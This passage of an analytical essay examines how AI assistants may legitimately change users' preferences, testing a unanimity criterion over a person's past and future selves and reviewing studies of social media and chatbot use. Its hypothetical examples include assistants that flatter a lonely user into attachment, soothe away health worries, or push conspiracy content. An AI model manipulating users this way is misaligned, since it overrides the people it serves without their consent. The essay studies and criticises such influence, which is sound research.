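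Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that people also have preferences about how their preferences form, which the paper calls "preference-change preferences". Someone may endorse what she now wants and still object to how she came to want it. The paper cites the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with autonomy, because a person who doesn't know what caused a preference can't correctly understand why she has it. On this account, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not.

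Suggesting the choir to Maya passes this standard if the assistant tells her why it is suggesting it. Nightly company probably fails, because flattery tends to work only while she believes the praise is sincere.

A defender of voting can accommodate part of this view by letting selves score the process as well as the outcome. Carroll and colleagues would like their model to allow this. If newcomer Maya scored "becoming attached through flattery" at −10, her total for nightly company would fall from +2 to −8, and she would veto it even if only actual selves could vote. But this protects only people who object to the process. If newcomer Maya didn't mind flattery, the policy would pass, though Colburn's objection would still apply.

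The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann calls the underlying question the problem of legitimate value change. Carroll and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues both cite her work and treat the question of which changes are legitimate as open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do suggest that a good assistant would let a person's values grow through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Since nobody chooses drift, including it suggests that a change can be legitimate without the person having approved it in advance.

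Sugden, who doubted that Thomas had any stable preference about his operation, abandons approval altogether and argues that economists should ask what opportunities a person has, not whether she gets what she prefers. Nobody then has to choose between January Alice and June Alice, because each can use whatever options are open to her. This approach works well against an assistant that hides the salads or cancels orders, but badly against one that soothes, because soothing leaves every option in place and changes only which one Alice takes. The approach also makes it hard to explain why an assistant should do as January Alice asked, since she wanted fewer options.

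### One person or several selves

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection to the vote. They say that dividing a person into "time-slices" and combining their preferences raises hard questions about how to weight them, and also ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. They cite the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argued that someone with one body and one life to lead has to decide as a single agent. Suppose Maya promises her choir that she will sing in the spring concert, but would rather stay at home on a wet Tuesday. She goes because she made the promise, and she thinks of it as her own rather than as an obligation inherited from someone else.

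Hédoin applies a similar thought to economics. In his view, selves can have preferences but only persons can have values or autonomy, so we can't tell whether a policy respects anyone's autonomy by analyzing selves alone. He would ask whether a reasonable person, knowing her own failings, would consent to a rule that sometimes overrides her preferences. On that view, January Alice's instruction came from Alice as a person, and the assistant should ask whether she agreed to be held to it.

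Defenders of the vote can accept that Alice is one person. Dividing her into selves is only a way of recording that she gave two conflicting instructions, and the assistant can't work out which one to follow from the fact that she is one person. If she has thought about both and settled the matter, her present preference already reflects that. If she hasn't, the assistant still has to do something when she orders the burger. A person's attachment to her promises can also be part of her cognitive state in Carroll and colleagues' model.

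This answers the charge that the model misdescribes people, but not Hédoin's point about consent. The unanimity test estimates whether each self would agree to a policy, and predicting agreement is different from getting permission. For example, a doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with the ideal of a good assistant, whose standards the people affected would negotiate and agree on. When someone must choose between options she can't easily compare, such an assistant would help her make an informed decision without trying to pick the best life for her. Micah Carroll co-wrote both papers, so the two proposals are probably better read as successive attempts at the same problem than as competing positions. The ideal fits Maya's case well but helps less with Sam, who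 wants one kind of assistance on Saturday and another on Sunday.

### Whether a legitimacy filter defeats the purpose

If the test counts only legitimately formed selves, someone has to decide which influences are legitimate, a question Carroll and colleagues had hoped to avoid. The two selves' scores can't show that singer Maya should count and attached Maya shouldn't, just as the numbers couldn't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's.

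The test without a filter isn't neutral either. Attached Maya's veto depends on whether the developer gave the assistant a way to produce her. Sam's verdict depends on a baseline that somebody chose. A developer who removes flattery from the assistant's options has in effect applied a legitimacy filter at the design stage, perhaps without calling it one.

Applying a filter requires judging whether the assistant deceived Maya, hid what it was doing or exploited her loneliness. That is a narrower judgment than the one unanimity was meant to avoid, which is whether a life with a choir is better than a life with a chatbot. People who disagree about good lives can often agree about deception, and some institutions already make such judgments. *Constructive Alignment* gives the example of informed consent in medicine, where bioethicists distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those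 formed under coercion or illness.

A filter works less well when a preference has several causes. Sam's love of Saturday nights may come partly from advertising, partly from his friends and partly from the assistant's tips. Such a preference can be partly legitimate, but the filter must either give that self a veto or deny it one. A strict filter might also exclude selves that the assistant had no part in forming. The woman who says she has no wish to study would lose her vote because of what her family did to her, and an assistant that then enrolled her over her objections would be overriding her to protect her autonomy. A designer could avoid this by applying the filter only to preferences that the assistant itself produced. Attached Maya would then lose her vote, while Saturday Sam and the woman would keep theirs. This narrower filter would guard against the assistant's own manipulation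 but would not address harm done by others.

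## When the unanimity test rejects everything or settles nothing

Even after a designer settles which of Maya's selves vote and what they compare the assistant with, the unanimity test can be vacuous. It may pass only inaction, as it does for Bob, or it may pass so many policies that it can't guide a choice, as it does for Taylor, who would be better off in either career than stuck.

### When doing nothing is the only policy that passes

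Carroll and colleagues note that ParetoUD lets a system act only where the selves' disagreement is in some sense limited, but they don't specify the sense. A standard theorem about convex sets makes it exact when the person has finitely many selves and the system can choose between policies at random. Some policy is strictly better than inaction for every self exactly when no weighting of the selves makes inaction the best policy. A weighting gives each self a nonnegative number, at least one of them positive. This condition and the proof below are not in Carroll and colleagues' paper.

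One half of the proof is short. Suppose some weighting makes inaction best, yet some policy gives every self a gain. The weighted sum of those gains is above zero, while the sum for inaction is zero, so inaction wasn't best.

For the other half, imagine a graph on which each policy is a point. Its horizontal position shows how much January Alice gains over inaction, and its height shows how much June Alice gains. Inaction lies where the axes cross. If the assistant can draw lots between two policies, an even chance of each gives each Alice the average of her two gains, and other odds give the other points on the straight line between the policies. The points therefore form a convex shape, one without dents or holes.

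A policy that both Alices strictly prefer to inaction would lie in the upper right quarter of the graph, which is also convex. If there is no such policy, the shape and the quarter don't overlap, and the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that a straight line can run between them. The line must pass through the point where the axes cross, because inaction belongs to the shape and is also the corner of the quarter. It can't slope upwards, or it would cut through the quarter. So it consists of the points where

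w₁ × (January Alice's gain) + w₂ × (June Alice's gain) = 0

for some weights that aren't negative. Every policy lies on this line or on the far side of it from the quarter. None has a weighted total above zero, so inaction is best under those weights. With three selves the line becomes a plane, and the argument works the same way for any larger number.

Each time the system shows conspiracy theories, natural Bob loses 110 and influenced Bob gains 200, so all the policies lie on one downward line. If natural Bob has a weight of 20 and influenced Bob a weight of 11, each showing subtracts 2,200 and adds 2,200, so every policy has a weighted total of zero. No policy can therefore benefit both Bobs, however many steps there are or however the system randomises. The same is true whenever one self's gain is always a fixed multiple of the other's loss.

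Alice's selves also disagree about each dinner, but a mixture can suit both. A salad is worth 3 to January Alice and −2 to June Alice, so January Alice gains 1.5 for each unit June Alice loses. A burger is worth 12 to June Alice and −4 to January Alice, so June Alice gains 3 for each unit January Alice loses. With two selves and two such actions, some mixture helps both if the product of these two ratios exceeds 1, and here it is 4.5. If the burger were worth only 2 to June Alice, the product would be 0.75. Weights of 4 for January Alice and 7 for June Alice would then give each dinner a total of −2, so no plan for the week would pass the test.

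Drawing lots is less convincing for a single evening than for many. A 70 per cent chance of salad and a 30 per cent chance of a burger gives January Alice an expected gain of 0.9 and June Alice one of 2.2, so the lottery passes the unanimity test. But if the draw comes up salad, June Alice is 2 worse off than if she had found her own dinner. Over many evenings she also gets burgers, and her average gain comes close to 2.2.

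A policy can also pass by helping some selves and leaving the others exactly as well off. If an action gives June Alice 5 and January Alice nothing, it passes, even though inaction ties for best when all the weight is on January Alice. In a finite model, if inaction is best under some weighting that gives every self more than zero, the test is vacuous in the strict sense, meaning that it passes only policies that every self finds exactly as good as inaction.

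P*, the criterion that Bernheim and Rangel built from choices, is vacuous for a much wider range of helpers. If all of a person's choices count, nothing on a menu can beat what she picks from it, because she picks it while the alternatives are available. By this criterion, an assistant that only swaps one dinner on Alice's menu for another never improves on her pick. For an improvement to be possible, the assistant has to add something to the menu, such as the same dinner at a lower price, or the economist has to discard some of her choices.

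### How the number of selves matters

Adding a self can never enlarge the set of policies that pass, because all the old conditions still apply. Carroll and colleagues observe that an extra self also weakens the requirement of Pareto efficiency. Suppose two selves gain 7 and 14 from one plan and 6 and 12 from another. The second plan is inefficient. If a third self gains 1 from the first plan and 5 from the second, both plans are efficient, and the rule can no longer be used to choose between them.

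A toy calculation, which describes no real person, shows how fast the vetoes can build up. Suppose an assistant has 20 possible actions, and each self approves or rejects each action by a separate toss of a fair coin. With n selves, the chance that at least one action wins every vote is

1 − (1 − ½ⁿ)²⁰

If each self independently has a 50 per cent chance of approving each action, the chance that at least one of 20 actions passes the unanimity test is about 93 per cent with 3 selves and 2 per cent with 10. Each extra self halves the chance that a given action passes, so an assistant would need to consider roughly 2,700 actions to have the same 93 per cent chance with 10 selves.

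But the assistant can also mix its actions. Suppose the sizes of the gains and losses vary independently of the coin tosses. Each action divides the possible weightings of the selves into those that favour it over inaction and those that don't. Counting the regions that 20 such divisions create shows that the chance that some mixture passes equals the chance of at least n heads in n + 19 tosses.

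| Number of selves | Some single action passes | Some mixture passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 2% | 97% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 50% |
| 30 | almost 0 | 8% |

Ten selves who would veto nearly every action on its own will usually accept some mixture of actions. To find one, the designer must know how much each self gains or loses, not just how each would vote. The mixture may also need as many as ten actions, including some that a given self strongly dislikes.

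One person's selves share a body, a history and most of their tastes, so their votes are correlated, and unanimity is far more likely than if they voted by independent coin tosses. Suppose half of the actions are good and half are bad, and each self has a 90 per cent chance of approving a good action and a 10 per cent chance of approving a bad one. Each self still approves half of all the actions, but a given action now gets all 10 votes about 17 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 actions does so rises from 2 per cent to 98 per cent.

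The selves' judgments can also be negatively correlated. If two selves always vote against each other, no action passes, however many actions are available. This kind of disagreement is most likely over actions that steer a person, because steering tends to create a later self who approves of it while the earlier self remains opposed. Finding Alice a cheaper dinner, by contrast, would probably pass even with a hundred of her selves voting. The number of selves may therefore matter less than whether the assistant's useful actions are also the ones that change people.

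### When too many policies pass

Suppose Taylor could enter any of ten careers, each new self would like her own career best, and every self would rank being stuck last. All ten careers pass the unanimity test. All ten are also efficient, because moving Taylor out of any of them would make the self it produced worse off. Efficiency can't exclude an option that produces a self who likes it best, however little the other selves think of it, so it narrows the choice least when the system has the most power over the person.

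The test correctly ranks every career above being stuck, but the system still has to pick one, and its pick decides who Taylor becomes. Since ParetoUD accepts any tie-break, the order in which the careers are listed or a rounding error in the solver could determine the choice.

Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar small case, loosely based on an experiment on shoppers. Someone chooses strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes no jam when there are thirty. Taking nothing could be best for her, since she chose it from the full range. Strawberry could also be best, since she chose it whenever the decision was simple. Their criterion accepts both. This does no harm when the choice is about jam, and an economist can honestly say that the evidence supports either answer. An assistant that has to act for Taylor still has to decide what to do.

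### Relaxing the veto

The simplest relaxation passes a policy if no self loses more than some amount ε. It would overrule petty vetoes, such as the week-1 self's refusal to lose half a unit to save her successor 5. But unless the selves' scores share a scale, the same ε can be a large loss for one and a trivial loss for another, so choosing it requires the comparison that the unanimity test avoids. A designer could set ε as a share of the distance between each self's best and worst outcomes. Over three steps, natural Bob's totals range from 30 to −300, so 5 per cent of his range is 16.5. This would permit a 15 per cent chance of showing him conspiracy theories once, since one showing lowers his total by 110.

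Any tolerance above zero stops the test from rejecting everything, but only trivially, because the system can always take a forbidden action with a small enough probability. Small losses also add up if the tolerance applies separately to each decision, so a designer would have to set one limit for the whole policy. Carroll and colleagues do not propose one.

A supermajority rule would let an action pass if, say, eight in ten selves approve. In the coin-toss model with 20 actions and 10 selves, this raises the chance that at least one action passes from 2 per cent to 68 per cent. But the rule no longer guarantees that every self does at least as well as under inaction, and the outvoted selves may lose any amount.

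A supermajority rule also needs a meaningful way to count selves. A modeller could describe influenced Bob as five selves with five degrees of conviction and natural Bob as one, giving influenced Bob five votes out of six. Duplicates don't affect the unanimity test, because one veto has the same effect as five. Weighting each self by how long it lasts wouldn't help, because the assistant could gain votes by prolonging the selves that approve. Carroll and colleagues don't propose a supermajority rule for a person's selves, and this objection is a good reason not to.

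A third relaxation applies the test only to some decisions. An assistant could fill Alice's ordinary orders as she gives them and consult all her selves only before doing something likely to change her. This removes many pointless vetoes but gives up protection against gradual steering, since orders that are harmless individually may do harm over a year. Someone also has to judge which decisions are likely to change her, which is easier for an offer to manage her whole diet than for a friendly remark.

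*Constructive Alignment* restricts how the system may influence a person rather than which outcomes are allowed, so no self can veto burgers. The person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about how her preferences may change, determine which policies the system may use. They can govern how far it shifts her wants or beliefs, whether it sets short-term wants against longer-term values, and whether it shapes what she comes to care about. January Alice and June Alice might well agree on such limits, since both may dislike an assistant soothing them into new tastes.

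The approach works only if a person's meta-preferences stay the same while her ordinary preferences change. The economist David George made a similar point about welfare in 2001. As Carroll and colleagues summarise him, most changes affect ordinary preferences, and an economist can still judge a person's welfare as long as her higher-order preferences don't change with them. If months of soothing left Alice wishing that she still cared about her health, that wish would count against the assistant. If the soothing changed that wish too, so that she was content to have her worries soothed away, the designer would have to take the limits from an earlier Alice and would again be choosing between her selves.

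If a legitimacy filter removes every self, no one is left to object, so every policy passes. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of people who are otherwise similar but whose decision-making is sound. If an assistant has influenced someone since childhood, it could be difficult to find a similar person whom no assistant has influenced.

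### Sharing the gains among the selves

None of these relaxations helps Taylor, whose selves already agree that any career is acceptable. In such a case, a designer can do as Carroll and colleagues suggest and divide the gains over inaction fairly among the selves.

Suppose stuck Taylor rates becoming a cook 5 points above staying stuck, Taylor the cook rates it 10 above, and Taylor the teacher 2 above. They rate becoming a teacher 5, 3 and 6 points above staying stuck, respectively. The system can also draw lots. Three well-known rules then give three different answers, and each rule is sensitive to different features of the model.

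| Rule | Chance that Taylor becomes a cook | If the teacher's scores are ten times larger | If the modeller counts nine identical teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest product of gains | 54% | 54% | 0% |
| Largest gain for the worst-off self | 27% | any chance from 29% up | 27% |

The product rule is unaffected by each self's scale but depends on the number of selves, while the worst-off rule is unaffected by duplicate selves but depends on the scale. A designer who distrusts both the scale and the count can't safely rely on any of the three rules.

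It is also unclear what fairness means here. When five friends share a restaurant booking, all five live with the choice of restaurant. If Taylor becomes a cook, Taylor the teacher never exists, and it is hard to say what she has lost or why a lottery should have given her a chance. Stuck Taylor does exist and has a stake in both futures, but she values them equally. The best argument for a lottery may be that it keeps the developer's interests out of the decision. That is a reason to limit the developer's power, and it holds even if nobody owes anything to a teacher who never exists.

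Fairness rules can do worse when they replace the unanimity test than when they are applied after it. Carroll and colleagues informally considered maximising the sum, the product or the worst-off self's score, and thought these would not necessarily lead to better influence than the eight rules they had compared. They also cite a 2013 model of collective decisions by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, in which the best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes if those actions bring people's later preferences into line and so guarantee agreement from then on. If fairness is used only to choose among policies that pass the unanimity test, the earlier selves can veto such a policy, but only if they have a vote and object strongly enough, since they judge only the policy's total score.

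### Whether a verdict of inaction is useful

When only inaction passes the test, Carroll and colleagues advise reconsidering whether to build the system. On this view, the result is useful because it shows that the system can't help this person without going against one of her selves.

The proof shows that the verdict means only that some weighting of the selves makes inaction best, and that weighting may or may not be reasonable. For inaction to be best, natural Bob has to count at least 1.8 times as much as influenced Bob, which most people would accept. The numbers are the same for Diana and her trainer, but many people would refuse to count tired Diana at least 1.8 times as much as energised Diana. In the altered version of Alice's dinners, where the burger is worth only 2 to June Alice, inaction is best only if her weight is between 1.5 and 2 times January Alice's. A designer could publish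 such ranges with the verdict, so that readers could see whether it depends on a plausible view of the person or on weights that happen to fall in a narrow range. The ranges would be meaningful only if the selves' scores shared a unit.

The verdict also applies only to the actions on the list. Adding an action that creates no new selves can't remove any policy that already passes, and it may give the selves something to trade. If Diana's trainer could also find her a cheaper gym, both Dianas might accept the combination. When the result is vacuous, it often makes sense to redesign the product, or remove whatever creates the opposed self, before giving up on it.

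As a general rule, the advice would forbid too much. Suppose a seven-year-old would rather stay at home than learn to read, and rates every school day by that preference, including the days after she has changed her mind. She would veto school, but few people would conclude that schools shouldn't exist. The usual reply is that a young child's vote shouldn't count, and Bernheim and Rangel say that an analyst might regard young children's decisions as inherently suspect. But that reply excludes a voter for a reason the test doesn't provide, just as the developer of Diana's trainer wants to exclude tired Diana.

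The two cases still differ. Parents, teachers and legislators have argued openly for generations about why a child's refusal doesn't settle whether she goes to school, but a company that trains an assistant to push tired people off the couch may never have noticed that it was overruling anyone. A verdict of inaction is useful to the company even if it builds the trainer anyway, because it can learn from the verdict which self's objection it has to answer. The company might reply that energised Diana bought the trainer knowing she would resent it in the evenings, and Diana could tell the company whether that was true.

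## What people's judgments before and after show

To learn whether Diana's two selves agree about the trainer, the company would have to ask her on the couch and again after the workout. How much the unanimity test permits depends on how often such answers differ, and we can't learn that from invented people. Researchers have asked real people the same question more than once, though usually only days or weeks apart.

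### The same patients a week later

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add and how many drinks a day the patient had before the diagnosis. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the facts in a different order so that people wouldn't remember the pairs.

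The analysis covers the 404 people who finished at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were more consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient than when the facts were evenly split.

A unanimity test could count every such lapse as a veto. Suppose ten of Alice's selves all approve of a policy, but each independently has a chance within this range of giving an out-of-character answer. The chance that all ten say yes is 54 per cent at the low end and 11 per cent at the high end. A designer who polled Alice ten times would often reject a policy that none of her selves really objected to. Repeating questions within one sitting would help separate lapses from real changes, because few people revise their values in half an hour. If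 Alice contradicts herself as often within one evening as she does across two evenings a fortnight apart, her values probably haven't changed over the fortnight.

Keswani and colleagues wanted AI systems to follow considered changes of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness or inattention. To look for the difference, they estimated how much weight each person gave each fact by fitting a simple statistical model to that person's answers in each session. They then split the participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and of their models. On both measures, 147 people were in the steadier half and 153 in the less steady half. A median split puts about half of any group on the less steady side, so these counts don't show that instability is common.

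People with steady answers relied on fewer facts over the sessions, perhaps because they were working out what mattered most to them, or because they were tired and taking shortcuts. People with unsteady answers kept using many facts, and most also kept changing how much weight they gave each one. This could mean that they judged each case on its merits or that they had no settled view. Lapses were more frequent on pairs that a person found difficult, so they weren't pure chance. But Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone rarely show why someone changed their mind, and recommended asking people for their reasons.

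This instability is a practical problem for an assistant that learns what someone wants from her past choices. Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, mispredicted that person's other answers 16 percentage points more often for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. In three of four tests, the errors for the unsteady group also grew as the training answers got older.

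The 6 to 20 per cent includes lapses as well as changed values, so it probably overstates how much people's values changed in those two weeks. The choices also had no consequences for the participants. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

### Living with a change before judging it

Researchers can use field experiments to ask people about a change they have lived through. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised experiment in which Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Deactivation led people to spend more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than before and put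 a lower value on it.

Suppose a user would want 100 dollars to give up Facebook for a month, and after a month away would want only 85. If someone offers her 90 dollars, her earlier self turns it down and her later self thinks it's a good deal, so the offer fails the unanimity test. The two prices don't show whether she has learned that she can do without Facebook or has lost a habit and some of the enjoyment that came with it.

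Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, also asked people to predict their own behaviour. About 2,000 American adults let the researchers record their use of web browsers and five apps (Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube) and answered four surveys at three-week intervals. Some randomly chosen participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. A separate random assignment determined who could set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override it immediately.

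Participants' limits on their own use reduced it by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78 per cent set ones tight enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, people would give up 4.20 dollars for three weeks' access to the limit-setting feature.

These limits resemble January Alice's instruction to refuse fast food, except that each day's self could cancel the next day's limit. Most people didn't, so their later selves kept renewing the decision, but they did so a day ahead of the scrolling it restricted. Someone whose phone had just cut her off at eleven at night might have judged the limit differently, and a record of which limits people kept doesn't include her judgment at that moment.

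The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. People who had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes less a day than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, so paying the earlier self had changed what the later self wanted. Both the payments and the limits brought people's screen time closer to what they called ideal, and people reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones. Those who were paid also reported better concentration, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly.

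Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of habit and self-control to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use they recorded, or about 48 minutes a day. On that estimate, people would have chosen the other 69 per cent in advance, so their earlier and later selves disagree about less than a third of their use. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The participants were also volunteers, studied during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting their limits.

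The evidence on nudges comes mainly from the earlier self. Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate real interventions as ways of changing their own diet, exercise, drinking, smoking and finances. On average, participants accepted all of them except a financial one that was not transparent. They preferred transparent interventions, but their belief that an intervention would work predicted acceptance at least as well. They accepted interventions partly because they wanted to change. This suggests that many earlier selves would accept a nudge that served a goal they already had. The study doesn't show how many would veto one, because an average rating can be favourable even when a sizeable minority refuses.

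### What chatbot users say afterwards

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to tell an AI chatbot or a human stranger about it. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of that choice. Afterwards, participants said which they would choose next time. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The difference also held among people who had first chosen a human.

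According to Shi and colleagues, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again. Their group sizes also let us compare these choices with the ones the same people made beforehand.

| Talked to | People | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 529 | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap comes from people who talked to a stranger and then shifted away from AI. The group that talked to an AI hardly changed its preferences overall, though individuals may have switched in both directions. So for these brief chats, the result is better evidence that people come to favour whichever partner they have tried than that chatbots are especially attractive.

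A longer experiment with OpenAI gives stronger evidence of a shift. 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days, and their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. If Alice talked to an assistant about her worries every day for a month, she would probably be more willing to confide in it when she judged it at the end than she was at the start.

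People can choose a chatbot again and still wish they had never started using it, so a repeated choice doesn't show that they approve of the change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes repeated endorsement, which is a behavioural signal, from increased use and from reported outcomes such as lower satisfaction with human relationships.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations or of a survey they had filled in, and for others it had no information about them. At the end, participants rated how much they regretted the information they had shared and the decisions they had made during the study. Personalising the chatbot made no significant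 difference to their regret.

That doesn't show that regret was low, because the study compared kinds of chatbot and everyone in it used one. The analysis also leaves out the 108 people who began the sessions but didn't finish, and anyone who regretted taking part on the second day could well have been among them.

The participants' standards also changed. After five days they agreed more strongly that people may share intimate information with AI systems (up 0.74 points on the study's scale) and that people may seek friendship from chatbots (up 0.47 points). Someone who has come to think it normal to confide in a chatbot has less reason to regret having done so. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the conversations and how much from answering the same questions twice.

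*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks, while the no-chatbot group answered surveys only at the start and the end. This design comes closest to Carroll and colleagues' do-nothing baseline.

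Over longer periods, later selves are hard to find. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered again, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots. Depending on what the other 743 did, between 9 and 72 per cent of the original users had stopped. Even with an exact figure, we wouldn't know how many left with regrets and how many had lost interest.

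### Knowing the later verdict in advance

An assistant that waits a year for Alice's judgment gets it too late to act on it, so a designer who wants to count her later self's judgment has to predict it. The most obvious person to ask for that prediction is Alice.

People can predict some of their own behaviour well. In *Digital Addiction*, the control group underestimated its screen time over the next period by only 6.1 minutes a day (about 4 per cent). People who would be paid to cut back also predicted closely how much less they would use the apps after the payments stopped. But they barely acted on that knowledge before the payments began, cutting their use by at most 12 per cent of the reduction the model implies for someone who fully accounts for her own habits. The forecasts were also easy, because they concerned a familiar activity a few weeks ahead and the researchers reminded people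 of their recent use.

Feelings seem harder to predict. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) summarises research showing that people overestimate how long they will be happy after a success and miserable after a setback. One cause is that they don't foresee how well they will cope, and another is projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present state will last. Projection bias is a particular problem for the unanimity test, because an earlier self who expects her tastes to last will report her present verdict as her later self's.

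A designer could instead ask people who have already made the change, as Pettigrew's would-be adopter does when she talks to parents. Shi and colleagues' results show how such reports can mislead. People who had chosen an AI and got one rated their conversations higher than people who talked to a human. People who had asked for a human and got an AI didn't rate theirs clearly higher, even though the AI's messages were just as empathetic by the researchers' measure. A designer who surveyed only willing users would therefore overestimate how much unwilling users would like the chatbot. The would-be adopter could make a similar mistake, because most adoptive parents wanted to adopt.

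The same data give some support for learning from others. After five minutes with an AI, people who had asked for a human came to think it as emotionally supportive as people who had chosen an AI had expected it to be, but they still enjoyed the conversation less than those people did. In the kidney study, a single language model trained on all the participants' answers predicted individuals less well than models trained on each person's own answers. The two kinds of model also differed in design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

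Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried a third source, an AI simulation of the later self. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each weighing two options for an important decision, such as whether to apply to law or medical school. For each participant, a language model wrote the memories of a self thirty years older who had taken one of the options. The participant then talked for at least seven minutes to an aged, animated portrait that spoke in a copy of her voice.

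Of the participants who met a future self for each option, 34.2 per cent changed their decision, compared with 10.8 per cent of a control group who thought it over as they usually would. For another group, the system also invented a third option and a future self who had taken it. In that group, 20.0 per cent chose the third option, while 2.7 per cent of the control group switched to an option outside their original two. Meeting only one future self about doubled the share who switched to that self's option. But the groups who met only one had fewer than 40 people each, and these increases missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068 and 0.054), although the paper's abstract calls them significant.

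A simulated later self can therefore change the earlier one's vote. If January Alice talks to a simulation of June Alice before she decides about the burgers, the assistant has begun to steer her before any policy takes effect. The assistant could run the simulation without showing it to her, but then the forecast would have to be accurate, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues didn't build theirs for accuracy. They designed each future self to describe the best realistic outcome of its choice, and they warned that the simulations were aids to imagination, not predictions. A unanimity test that used such simulations as its later voters would pass almost anything, because each one would speak favorably of the life it describes.

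None of the studies described here reports whether the same people, asked before and after, would rather have had the AI system than not, which is the information the test requires. None compares a forecast of that verdict, whether from the person, people like her or a simulation, with what she later said. A month-long trial could do both. Researchers would collect all three forecasts at the start, give a random half of the participants an assistant, and ask everyone for a verdict at the end. The thirty-year forecasts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues simulated could not be checked against real answers until about 2055.
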